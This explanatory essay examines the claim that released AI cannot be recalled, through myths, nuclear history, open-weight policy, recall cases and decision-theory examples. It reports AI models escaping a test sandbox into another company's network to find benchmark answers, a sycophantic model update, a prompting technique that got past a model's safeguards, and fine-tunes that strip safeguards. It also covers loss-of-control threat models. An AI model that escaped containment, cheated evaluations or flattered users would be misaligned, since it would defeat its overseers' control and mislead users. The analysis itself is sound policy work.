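# Pandora's box and the genie out of the bottle: the argument that AI cannot be taken back

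## The two stories and the claim drawn from them

The argument that AI cannot be taken back starts from the factual claim that once a developer has released a powerful AI system, nobody can make it unavailable again. People who debate AI policy usually express this claim by saying that someone has "opened Pandora's box" or that "the genie is out of the bottle". Both phrases are older than computers, and both were long used in the debate about nuclear weapons before anyone applied them to AI. The claim leads some people to conclude that developers and governments should hold powerful systems back while they still can, and others to conclude that it is too late for control to achieve anything.

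### The jar and the bottle

In *Works and Days*, a Greek poem of about 700 BC, Hesiod presents Pandora as Zeus's revenge on human beings after Prometheus stole fire for them. Zeus has the gods make a woman, Pandora, and sends her as a gift to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus. Prometheus had warned his brother to send back anything that came from Zeus, but Epimetheus accepts her and understands what he has accepted only afterwards. Before Pandora came, people had lived without hard toil or sickness. She takes the lid off a great jar, and the evils inside scatter over land and sea. Only Hope stays behind, under the rim, and readers still disagree about whether the jar preserves hope for people or withholds it from them. Scholars usually trace the "box" to Erasmus, who in 1508 turned the Greek word for a storage jar, *pithos*, into *pyxis*, a box.

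Nobody in the poem gets the evils back into the jar. But Epimetheus could have refused the gift before the jar was opened, and he had good advice to do so.

The genie comes from "The Fisherman and the Jinni", a tale in the *Thousand and One Nights*. Burton tells it at length in his Victorian translation, *The Book of The Thousand Nights And A Night*. A poor fisherman casts his net four times a day. One day, his fourth cast brings up a copper jar with a lead cap bearing the seal of Solomon. He works the cap loose with a knife, and smoke pours out and thickens into a gigantic jinni, or spirit, who tells him to choose how he will die. Solomon had shut the jinni in the jar for rebellion. For the first hundred years, the jinni meant to make his rescuer rich, and after four hundred he was ready to grant three wishes. Nobody came, and in his anger he swore to kill whoever let him out.

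The fisherman saves himself with a question. How could so small a jar have held so huge a body? He says he will not believe it until he sees it. The jinni turns back into vapour and goes in, and the fisherman claps the cap on and threatens to throw the jar into the sea. (Burton explains in a note that the jinni is not merely stupid: the fisherman has put him under oath by the name of God.)

So the tale contradicts the proverb, because the genie does go back into the jar, though under rather special conditions. There is only one genie, he is standing beside the jar, the seal still works, and the fisherman acts at once. Pandora's evils are many, and they have dispersed before anyone can use the lid. A person who compares an AI system to either story is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the system resembles the situation in that story.

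### From the bomb to AI

Thorfin Hogness, a chemist who had directed a division of the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote about three months after Hiroshima that the bomb "has opened Pandora's box". The University of Chicago Magazine later republished his essay from its archive. Congress was then considering a law to keep atomic research secret. Hogness thought secrecy would bring no security, because everyone had already learned the greatest secret, which was that the bomb worked. He still thought people could influence the danger, and he wanted the United States to publish the basic science and seek an agreement among nations that there would be no more wars.

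Disney used the genie to give a more hopeful picture of atomic energy in *Our Friend the Atom*, which the American network ABC broadcast on 23 January 1957. *Science television in the Sputnik age* (Ockert, 2017) traces the programme to an approach from the Eisenhower administration, which was promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its presenter, the scientist Heinz Haber, told the fisherman's tale with a genie whose face loomed over a mushroom cloud. According to *Science, Magic, and the Atom in Tomorrowland*, published by Genealogies of Modernity, Disney kept the trick that gets the genie back into his vessel but had him released again only after he offered three wishes, so that he stood for atomic power that people had mastered.

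Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had drawn the opposite moral from the same tale. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) wrote that a "djinnee" in a bottle "had better be left there". He left out the fisherman's escape. Wiener was thinking of both the splitting of the atom and machines that make decisions, and he warned that people who handed their choices to such machines would still end up responsible for those choices.

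The investor Warren Buffett explicitly compared AI to nuclear weapons in May 2024, at the annual meeting of his company, Berkshire Hathaway. Fortune (2024) reported him as saying of nuclear weapons that he knew no way to get the genie back in the bottle, and that AI was somewhat similar. In the fuller quotation in Quartz, he says that AI is only "part way out of the bottle" and that somebody is going to develop it. These remarks contain two different claims, that people cannot reverse what has happened and that they cannot prevent what comes next.

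### The other meaning of "genie"

Writers on AI also use "genie" to mean a system that does what a person asked in a way the person did not want. Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". In Wiener's retelling, a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives the money as consolation for his son's death. Wiener compared the paw to a machine that cannot learn and so follows its instructions to the letter. He compared the jinni to a machine that can learn and may make decisions its makers would not have made.

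The security technologist Bruce Schneier uses "genie" in both senses in his Foreign Policy essay *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, which he reposted on his blog in August 2026. OpenAI had been testing two models on a benchmark that measures how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks. The models broke out of their isolated environment and got into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for the benchmark's answers. Schneier calls this genie behaviour, and he means what Wiener meant by the paw. The models pursued the goal as OpenAI had stated it, but by a route OpenAI had not intended. His title uses the other sense. Other models, some of them free to download, could have done the same, so he judges attempts at control futile.

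The two senses are independent. A developer can switch off a model that misinterprets every request if the model runs only on the developer's own servers, and a model that does exactly what its users intend may be impossible to withdraw.

### What "release" and "recall" mean

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a host, and people use it through an app or a programming interface.

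"Release" can therefore mean either publishing the weights or selling access to a service. Developers can also limit access to chosen customers. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its Mythos model to the general public because it was so good at finding flaws in software.

Recall means ending everyone's ability to use a released model. The developer of a closed model can come close to this by shutting down the service, provided nobody has stolen the weights. To recall an open-weight model, someone would have to delete or disable every copy.

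A capability is something a model can do, and more than one model can have the same capability. Finding software flaws is a capability, and Mythos is one model that has it. A capability can spread without anyone copying a model's weights. Schneier reports that the Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model, with more elaborate software around it, to reproduce Mythos's results in finding flaws. Proliferation includes both copying a model and building another that matches it. Even if a developer recalled every copy of a model, others could still have its capability.

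### Four things that people call irreversible

When people say that AI cannot be taken back, they may mean copies of a model, the knowledge of how to build one, society's dependence on such models, or control over a system that resists correction. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Copies are the simplest case. People who have downloaded Kimi K3 run it on their own machines without Moonshot, so the company cannot withdraw it. But having the weights does not mean they know how to train a similar model. The file contains neither the training data nor a description of the methods, and training a model takes far more computing power than running one. The existence of copies also does not show that anyone relies on them.

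Hogness's essay in the University of Chicago Magazine gives an example of knowledge that cannot be taken back. After Hiroshima, he wrote, every power knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and no secrecy law could make them forget it. That knowledge would survive the destruction of every existing bomb, just as knowledge of how to train an AI model would survive the deletion of every copy. Yet Hogness also thought that another country might not finish its own bomb a single day sooner if the United States handed over all the basic science, because other countries were held back by a lack of industrial capacity and technical skill. The fact that knowledge cannot be taken back therefore does not show that everyone can act on it right away.

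Dependence on AI is a matter of how much harm withdrawing it would do. Schneier argues in Foreign Policy that if AI writes most software, and newer models attack the code that older models wrote, defenders will need the most capable models to keep up. Taking those models away would leave the defenders exposed, even if it were technically easy. A hospital or a bank can also come to depend on a closed model that its developer could switch off in an afternoon. Heavy dependence is therefore not evidence that recall is impossible, only that people may be unwilling to attempt it, and a model that can't be recalled may be one that few people depend on.

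Wiener's most direct fear was loss of control. In an essay he wrote for the *New York Times* in 1949, which went unpublished for six decades, he argued that the more independence people give a learning machine, the more it could defy them. In a passage excerpted by Vice, he wrote that the genie would not willingly go back in the bottle. An example would be a system that copied itself to other computers and resisted attempts to shut it down. Arthur Samuel, a computing expert at IBM, rejected the comparison. "A machine is not a genie", he replied, as quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

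The OpenAI incident falls short of Wiener's fear. The models escaped a test environment, but Schneier describes no attempt by them to resist being stopped. The incident does show that release and control are separate matters, since one of the two models had not been released at the time. A developer could lose control of a system it had never offered to anyone. Conversely, even if Samuel was right that machines have no will, an obedient open-weight model could not be recalled once enough people had copied it.

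### The argument in steps

The shared premise that nobody can undo a release does not by itself imply any course of action. Each of the two conclusions depends on further premises, which people who use the proverbs often leave unstated. The argument for holding back is as follows.

1. Nobody can undo the release of this model.
2. Releasing it may do grave harm.
3. Release is still avoidable: neither this model nor an equivalent is out, and those who could release one are able to refrain.
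4. People should not take an avoidable step that may do grave harm and that they cannot undo.
5. So developers should not release this model.

Some people who argue this way want a permanent prohibition, while others want only a delay. Proposals to halt the training of more powerful systems apply the same reasoning earlier, to building a model rather than releasing it.

The argument that control is pointless has the same first step.

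1. Nobody can undo the release of a model.
2. What matters is already out: the people whose use of the capability causes concern can already get it.
3. Controls make no worthwhile difference to a capability that people already have and that nobody can take from them.
4. So governments and developers should stop trying to control it.

Buffett's remark that somebody is going to develop AI suggests a variant of the argument, which replaces the second step with the claim that the capability will come out soon whatever any one developer or government does. That is a prediction about competitors, and evidence about the copying of weights does not bear on it directly. If the prediction is right, it also gives a reason to doubt the third step of the argument for holding back, because one developer's decision not to release would not stop others from releasing.

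One capability can be "already out" while another is "still avoidable", but no single capability can be both at the same time. A person may consistently believe that the ability to find software flaws as well as Mythos does is already in general circulation, and that some more dangerous ability, which no model yet has, is still avoidable. Someone who says only that "AI" is out of the bottle has not said which capability is out, or who has it.

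## The case for holding back before release

The case for holding back starts from the claim that nobody can undo the release of a model. The evidence for this is strong for open-weight models, and people who favour openness accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, calls open-weight releases irreversible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) agree in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, although some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models.

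### Why nobody can recall published weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face and later changes its mind, the site can delete the files. Bengio and colleagues think deletion stops many casual users with bad intentions, who may not find another source. But anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted the weights on BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another's computers, so no central server holds it. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating.

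People also alter the weights they download, by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples) or compressing it to fit smaller machines. Each alteration changes the numbers, so a search for exact copies of the original will miss the altered versions. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Ben Brooks in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Most people who adapt a model have ordinary uses in mind, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that only one skilled team needs to do this for a given model, because it can publish the result for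 everyone else.

The company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse and close accounts. Once a model's weights are public, no one can monitor or cut off everyone who uses it. Researchers have tried to embed watermarks or fingerprints in a model to trace others derived from it, but these marks are harder to preserve when users can edit the weights.

The developer also cannot force anyone to install a fix. A flaw found after release remains in every copy, and in every product built on one, until whoever runs it replaces it. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

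Recalling a released model is possible in principle but impossible in practice, because everyone who holds a copy would have to cooperate, including the people who most want to keep it.

### Withdrawing a closed model

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

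In August of that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Its *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the model and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues contrast this release with the GPT-4o update, and note that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault as the update, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked people to switch.

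In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models. On 9 June it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defence partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and made it identify software flaws, and the US government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

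The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

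Anthropic could therefore take a model away from hundreds of millions of people, change its safeguards and give it back. That power depends on keeping the weights secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### Why irreversibility is a reason to wait

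The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Before physicists had done the work, nobody could be sure that this was impossible.

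On this picture, our having survived past inventions tells us little about whether we will survive the next one. Still, Bostrom thought that a complete halt to technological progress was unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe if it lasted. He preferred to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them.

Developers can test a model before releasing it, unlike the people in Bostrom's story, who cannot inspect a ball before drawing it. Two economics papers from 1974 explain why that opportunity has value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Development is irreversible, but people can still develop an untouched area later. If they expect to learn more about the area's worth, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits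 leaves out, even for someone who does not mind risk. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* similarly shows that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Releasing a model's weights, like developing the natural area in Arrow and Fisher's example, gives up that choice. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

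Suppose, purely for illustration, that releasing a model early brings a benefit b = 10. The model proves harmful with probability p = 5%, causing a loss L = 400, and otherwise it yields V = 100. Waiting one period gives up the early benefit but reveals whether the model is harmful, and the developer then releases it only if it is harmless.

| Choice | If harmless (95%) | If harmful (5%) | Expected value |
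|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, irreversibly | b + V = 110 | b − L = −390 | b + (1−p)V − pL = 85 |
| Wait one period | V = 100 | 0 | (1−p)V = 95 |
| Release now, with recall | b + V = 110 | b = 10 | b + (1−p)V = 105 |

A developer choosing only between releasing the model now and never releasing it would release it, because 85 is better than nothing. If the developer can also wait, waiting is better by 10. The value V doesn't affect this comparison, because the developer gets it from a harmless model either way. Waiting is better than irreversible release whenever pL exceeds b, and here pL is 20. The break-even probability is b/L, or 2.5%. At p = 2%, irreversible release is worth 100 and waiting is worth 98, so the same argument favours release.

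In this example, being able to recall the model is worth 20, the whole expected loss, but only if the developer notices the problem and acts before any damage occurs. OpenAI took several days to roll back its GPT-4o update, and the rollback could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice. If half of the loss comes before the recall, the value of recallable release falls to 95, which is no better than waiting.

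The example also assumes that waiting reveals whether the model is harmful. If testing catches only some harmful models, and the developer releases any model that passes, then with the original numbers waiting is worthwhile only if testing catches more than half of them. Real tests may not be that good. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger as telling Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update had generally looked good, and the problem became clear only after release.

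This weakens the case for simply waiting, but it strengthens the case for trying a model out in a form that the developer can withdraw. If some faults appear only in wide use, it matters a great deal whether the developer can still act when they do. (The example also leaves out rivals who might release an equivalent model anyway, which would change the calculation.)

### When the first mistake might be the last

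Some people apply the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks, and place the point of no return at building the system, before any release. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that people would have to make a dangerously capable AI safe on the "first critical try". He thought engineers could not learn from this failure, as they usually do, because it would kill everyone. TIME's *THE AI BAN WE NEED* (2025) bases its case for a ban on a similar premise, that "no one knows how to control" AIs vastly more competent than any human.

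Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that "governments need to act now to prohibit superintelligence" instead of waiting for another warning shot. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom seek such a ban, though whether governments could enforce one is a separate question.

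If this argument is right, keeping the weights secret does not help, because the danger comes from the system itself and could arise on the developer's own servers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open weights are not about to ruin something that the big companies have under control. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. A person whose main worry is superintelligence therefore has more reason to oppose training such a system than to oppose publishing its weights.

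In the numerical example, this version of the argument makes L enormous. If L is 1,000,000 and b is still 10, waiting is the better choice at any probability above 0.001%. Critics can fairly reply that such reasoning could forbid almost anything, since few people can rule out a disaster with that much confidence. Brooks argues in AI Frontiers that restrictions need estimates people can be confident in, and notes that the 2025 edition of the safety report found wide disagreement among experts about the likelihood of losing control of advanced AI. But if some informed people put the probability at several per cent and others near zero, a person who gives both groups some weight will end up far above 0.001%.

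Deciding when to stop waiting is harder. In the example, waiting one period answers the question. But if no test can show that a superintelligent system is safe, a delay will last until somebody finds another way to establish safety, and it may become a permanent ban.

### How much a release adds

Another objection is that the example should count only marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this idea central to the debate about open models. They asked researchers to compare a model with existing technology, such as a search engine, and to take existing defences into account. They found that most earlier misuse studies had not done this well enough to show what open models added.

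The comparison can reverse the conclusion. If people could already cause three-fifths of the damage with other tools, the release adds a loss of 160 instead of 400. Then pL is 8, less than the early benefit of 10, so the developer should release the model even though nobody can recall it.

OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the altered model did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and only slightly better in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that the model did "not substantially push the frontier". Anthropic objected to the suspension of Fable 5 with a similar comparison. In its tests, less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. If those results hold, withdrawing Fable 5 did little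 to keep that ability from attackers. Both companies had an interest in the result, but this is the right comparison to make.

The main reply is Bengio and colleagues' warning that each release may look acceptable while the total risk grows substantially. The benefits of successive releases may accumulate too, so this reply works best where a new model mostly replaces the benefits of the last one but leaves another lasting danger behind. Releases also raise the baseline for judging later ones. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. Because those models were already available, the marginal risk of gpt-oss looked small, and gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next release.

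Tse and colleagues therefore recommend both kinds of assessment. They would require the most testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones and much less for models that lag well behind. Developers would also periodically review the cumulative trend.

### What withholding costs

In the example, the only loss from waiting is the early benefit. Brooks thinks the real loss is larger and longer-lasting. If developers always keep open models behind the best closed ones, he argues in AI Frontiers, businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a few companies on terms they cannot inspect or control, which he calls "digital feudalism". In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) has a similar worry that research is not open if scientists can reach the frontier only by joining "a handful of secretive labs".

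Brooks compares the most capable models to the fire that Prometheus gave people, who shared it widely and wrote fire codes. (In Hesiod, fire is also what provoked Zeus to send Pandora.)

This objection uses the logic of option value against holding back, since concentrated power may also be hard to reverse. If waiting lets a few firms entrench themselves, at a lasting loss of 15, the value of waiting in the example falls from 95 to 80, below the 85 for irreversible release. Defenders of waiting can answer that a closed model can still be opened later, but the company that owns it decides, and it may have no reason to give up its advantage. Brooks points out that Meta, once a champion of open models, had delayed its largest one and suggested it might keep future models closed.

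Developers can reduce this drawback by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before access widened. The developer released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Each stage lets a developer learn more while it can still stop, although releasing the weights remains irreversible.

Brooks accepts that an open model may be impossible to withdraw, and he is willing to require independent evaluation before release if necessary. He disagrees with the case for holding back mainly about the burden of proof. He would allow open release by default and restrict it only on good evidence of unacceptable risk. But the best evidence about an open-weight model may arrive only after its release, when it is too late to act on it.

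### Recall in a government's hands

If a developer can recall a model, a government can also take it away from users. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the government order it received gave no specific details of the security concern. It complied within hours, but objected that a narrow way around the safeguards was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The controls ended after 18 days. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) noted the continuing risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models whenever it saw fit. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

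One reply is that the procedure was at fault. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments if they follow a transparent and fair process set out in law. Such a process would make arbitrary recalls less likely. It would not help users whose government ignores it, or foreign users whom the law does not protect, and these users gain the most security from open weights. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept its access on 12 June, but it could also have kept using the model if the government's concern had been justified.

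## The case that it is too late for control

In his essay on the OpenAI incident, Bruce Schneier accepts that nobody can recall an open-weight model and concludes that most attempts at control are useless. An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that controls what goes into the model and what happens to its output. He argues in Foreign Policy that a cheap model with a sophisticated harness can match an expensive one, so withholding the best models does not stop others from gaining the ability to attack computer systems. He also thinks the open-weight Kimi K3 rivals the leading American models, and that any technical lead US companies still have is a few months.

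He therefore calls many controls "futile": limiting models to selected users, export controls on models and chips, blocking certain queries, compulsory kill switches and pauses in research. He says most apply in only one country, most do not affect a model that someone runs on their own computer, and none accounts for how fast AI is developing around the world.

Schneier also thinks limits on US models weaken defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into its network, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards hindered the work. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) explains that the analysis meant submitting real attack commands, and the companies running the models could not tell whether they were helping a victim or an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and worked through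 more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Schneier wants the US government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced hacking abilities, so that defenders can have the best ones.

The two halves of this argument undermine each other. If open models are as good as closed ones, defenders who cannot use the closed ones lose little, and Hugging Face did manage with GLM-5.2. But if closed models are much better, keeping them from attackers does some good. Schneier could answer that defenders lose time in an emergency, and that Americans should not have to depend on Chinese models for their security. Those are real problems, but they are reasons to give more defenders access to closed models, and they do not show that limits on everyone else are useless.

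Others start from the same premise but want more control. The Winnipeg Free Press editorial *Time for AI guardrails is right now* (2026) says the genie is "most definitely out of the bottle" and unlikely to be put back, but still calls for guardrails. The research organisation FAR.AI published a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, whose subtitle calls them "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable". The speaker argues that anyone who takes AI safety seriously must also take these models' risks seriously. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* treats the spread of models that run on local hardware as a reason to look for an alternative to nuclear-style verification.

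### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument soon had a practical test. In mid-July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Within days, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covert "distillation", or training its model on the outputs of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Uren notes that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain how good K3 was.

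The officials complained mainly about theft. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats the more plausible case against Chinese open weights as an argument about trade. Banning a model at home may help protect American firms' revenue even if copies survive elsewhere, but attackers could still use those copies.

Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, credits Nvidia with organising it, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft, and Fortune (2026) described a coalition led by both. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes prohibition, arguing that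 defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and that closed models can also fail or be breached. It also warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

This is a more hopeful argument than Schneier's. The signatories opposed a ban because they thought open models were worth having, and most of their reasons would stand even if a ban could work. They also had commercial reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which did, signed within days. Anthropic did not sign. According to Willison, it said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it did call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

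Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as promised. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. From then on, a US ban could have stopped law-abiding American companies from using K3, but Schneier is right that it could not have taken the model away from a criminal who had a copy.

A week earlier, however, the release could still have been prevented, though not by Washington. Uren reports that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. He doubts that Beijing will be comfortable for long with Chinese companies publishing powerful hacking tools whose safeguards anyone can remove. K3 cannot be taken back, but the Chinese government can still influence whether Chinese companies keep publishing models like it.

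Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also expects the supply of open-weight models to end. He thinks governments will ban them after the first serious AI-assisted attack, and that campaigning for a ban before then would waste political capital. He thinks it is too early for control, which is almost the reverse of Schneier's view. But a ban after an attack will not recall the models that people have already downloaded. Alexander acknowledges the risk that AI could go from slightly helping bioterrorists to helping them enormously before anyone attempts a small attack that would serve as a warning.

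### Adapting to what will spread

Accepting that a capability will spread need not mean resignation. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner set out an alternative in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

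Toner agreed that such misuse could be catastrophic, but she thought an indefinite effort to prevent access would fail. The first model to reach a given level of capability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asked readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

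She calls the time between a leading developer reaching a capability and everyone else getting it an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could help operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued for such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. These measures reduce the expected harm from a capability without limiting its spread, and the paper presented them as a complement to controls on development and diffusion.

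Toner would also keep some controls. She favours keeping new frontier models private and letting open equivalents follow months or years later, because this lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts lengthen it too, since people can start preparing sooner. Schneier's conclusion that policy should turn to defence is a form of adaptation, but he and Toner disagree about how much a few months matter. He mentions the American lead only to dismiss it, whereas she thinks such a lead gives defenders time to act.

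There may not be enough time to adapt. Toner warns that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or that infrastructure operators could be very slow to change. She is also far less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

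### "It will happen anyway"

The release of today's model does not show that it is too late to control a stronger one that nobody has trained yet. Schneier lists research pauses among the measures he considers futile, but his evidence from Kimi K3 concerns an ability that people already have. Toner's essay separates the two cases. Export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from running eight of them in a basement, but they are a much more realistic way to limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a developer may need to train a frontier model.

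To reject a pause, the fatalist must also claim that somebody will build the stronger model whatever anyone does. Ancient philosophers knew a similar argument, which Cicero calls the idle argument in *de Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor won't change that, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero remarks that people who followed this reasoning would do nothing all their lives.

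The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He said that some events are "confatal", meaning that fate settles them together. Laius cannot be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife. Similarly, a patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover. Knowing that something will happen does not mean that it will happen whatever we do.

The same applies to the prediction that more powerful AI is coming, which may be true because companies keep paying for it and governments let them. A careful fatalist can avoid the mistake by arguing instead that enough other people are able and willing to build the system for our choice to make no difference. That claim could be true, but it needs evidence about those people, and it depends on who "we" are. A single company may be unable to change the outcome even if the United States and China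 together could.

The prediction also affects what it predicts. If a company trains a stronger model because it expects its rivals to do so, it gives those rivals a reason to do the same. And sometimes the prediction is wrong. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toner discussed a reported plan to supply the United Arab Emirates with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Companies argued that China would offer the same deal if the United States refused, but she thought this claim had no basis in what China could manufacture.

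### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objected in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it down almost without discussion. She argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, sometimes without any explicit agreement between countries. Scientists, funders and legislators in different places can reach similar decisions because they have similar reasons. She also noticed that people tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. An extra year would give safety researchers more time to work, and public opinion and relations between countries can change a great deal in a year.

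In her essay, Grace also questions whether AI development is an arms race. In her simple model, each of two players can build a weapon or hold back. A player who builds gives up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does. Grace next supposes that if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each player loses 10 units. One player's expected payoffs are then as follows.

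| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by matching the other, and both are best off if neither builds. Persuading a rival that you will hold back is therefore valuable, unlike in the original arms race.

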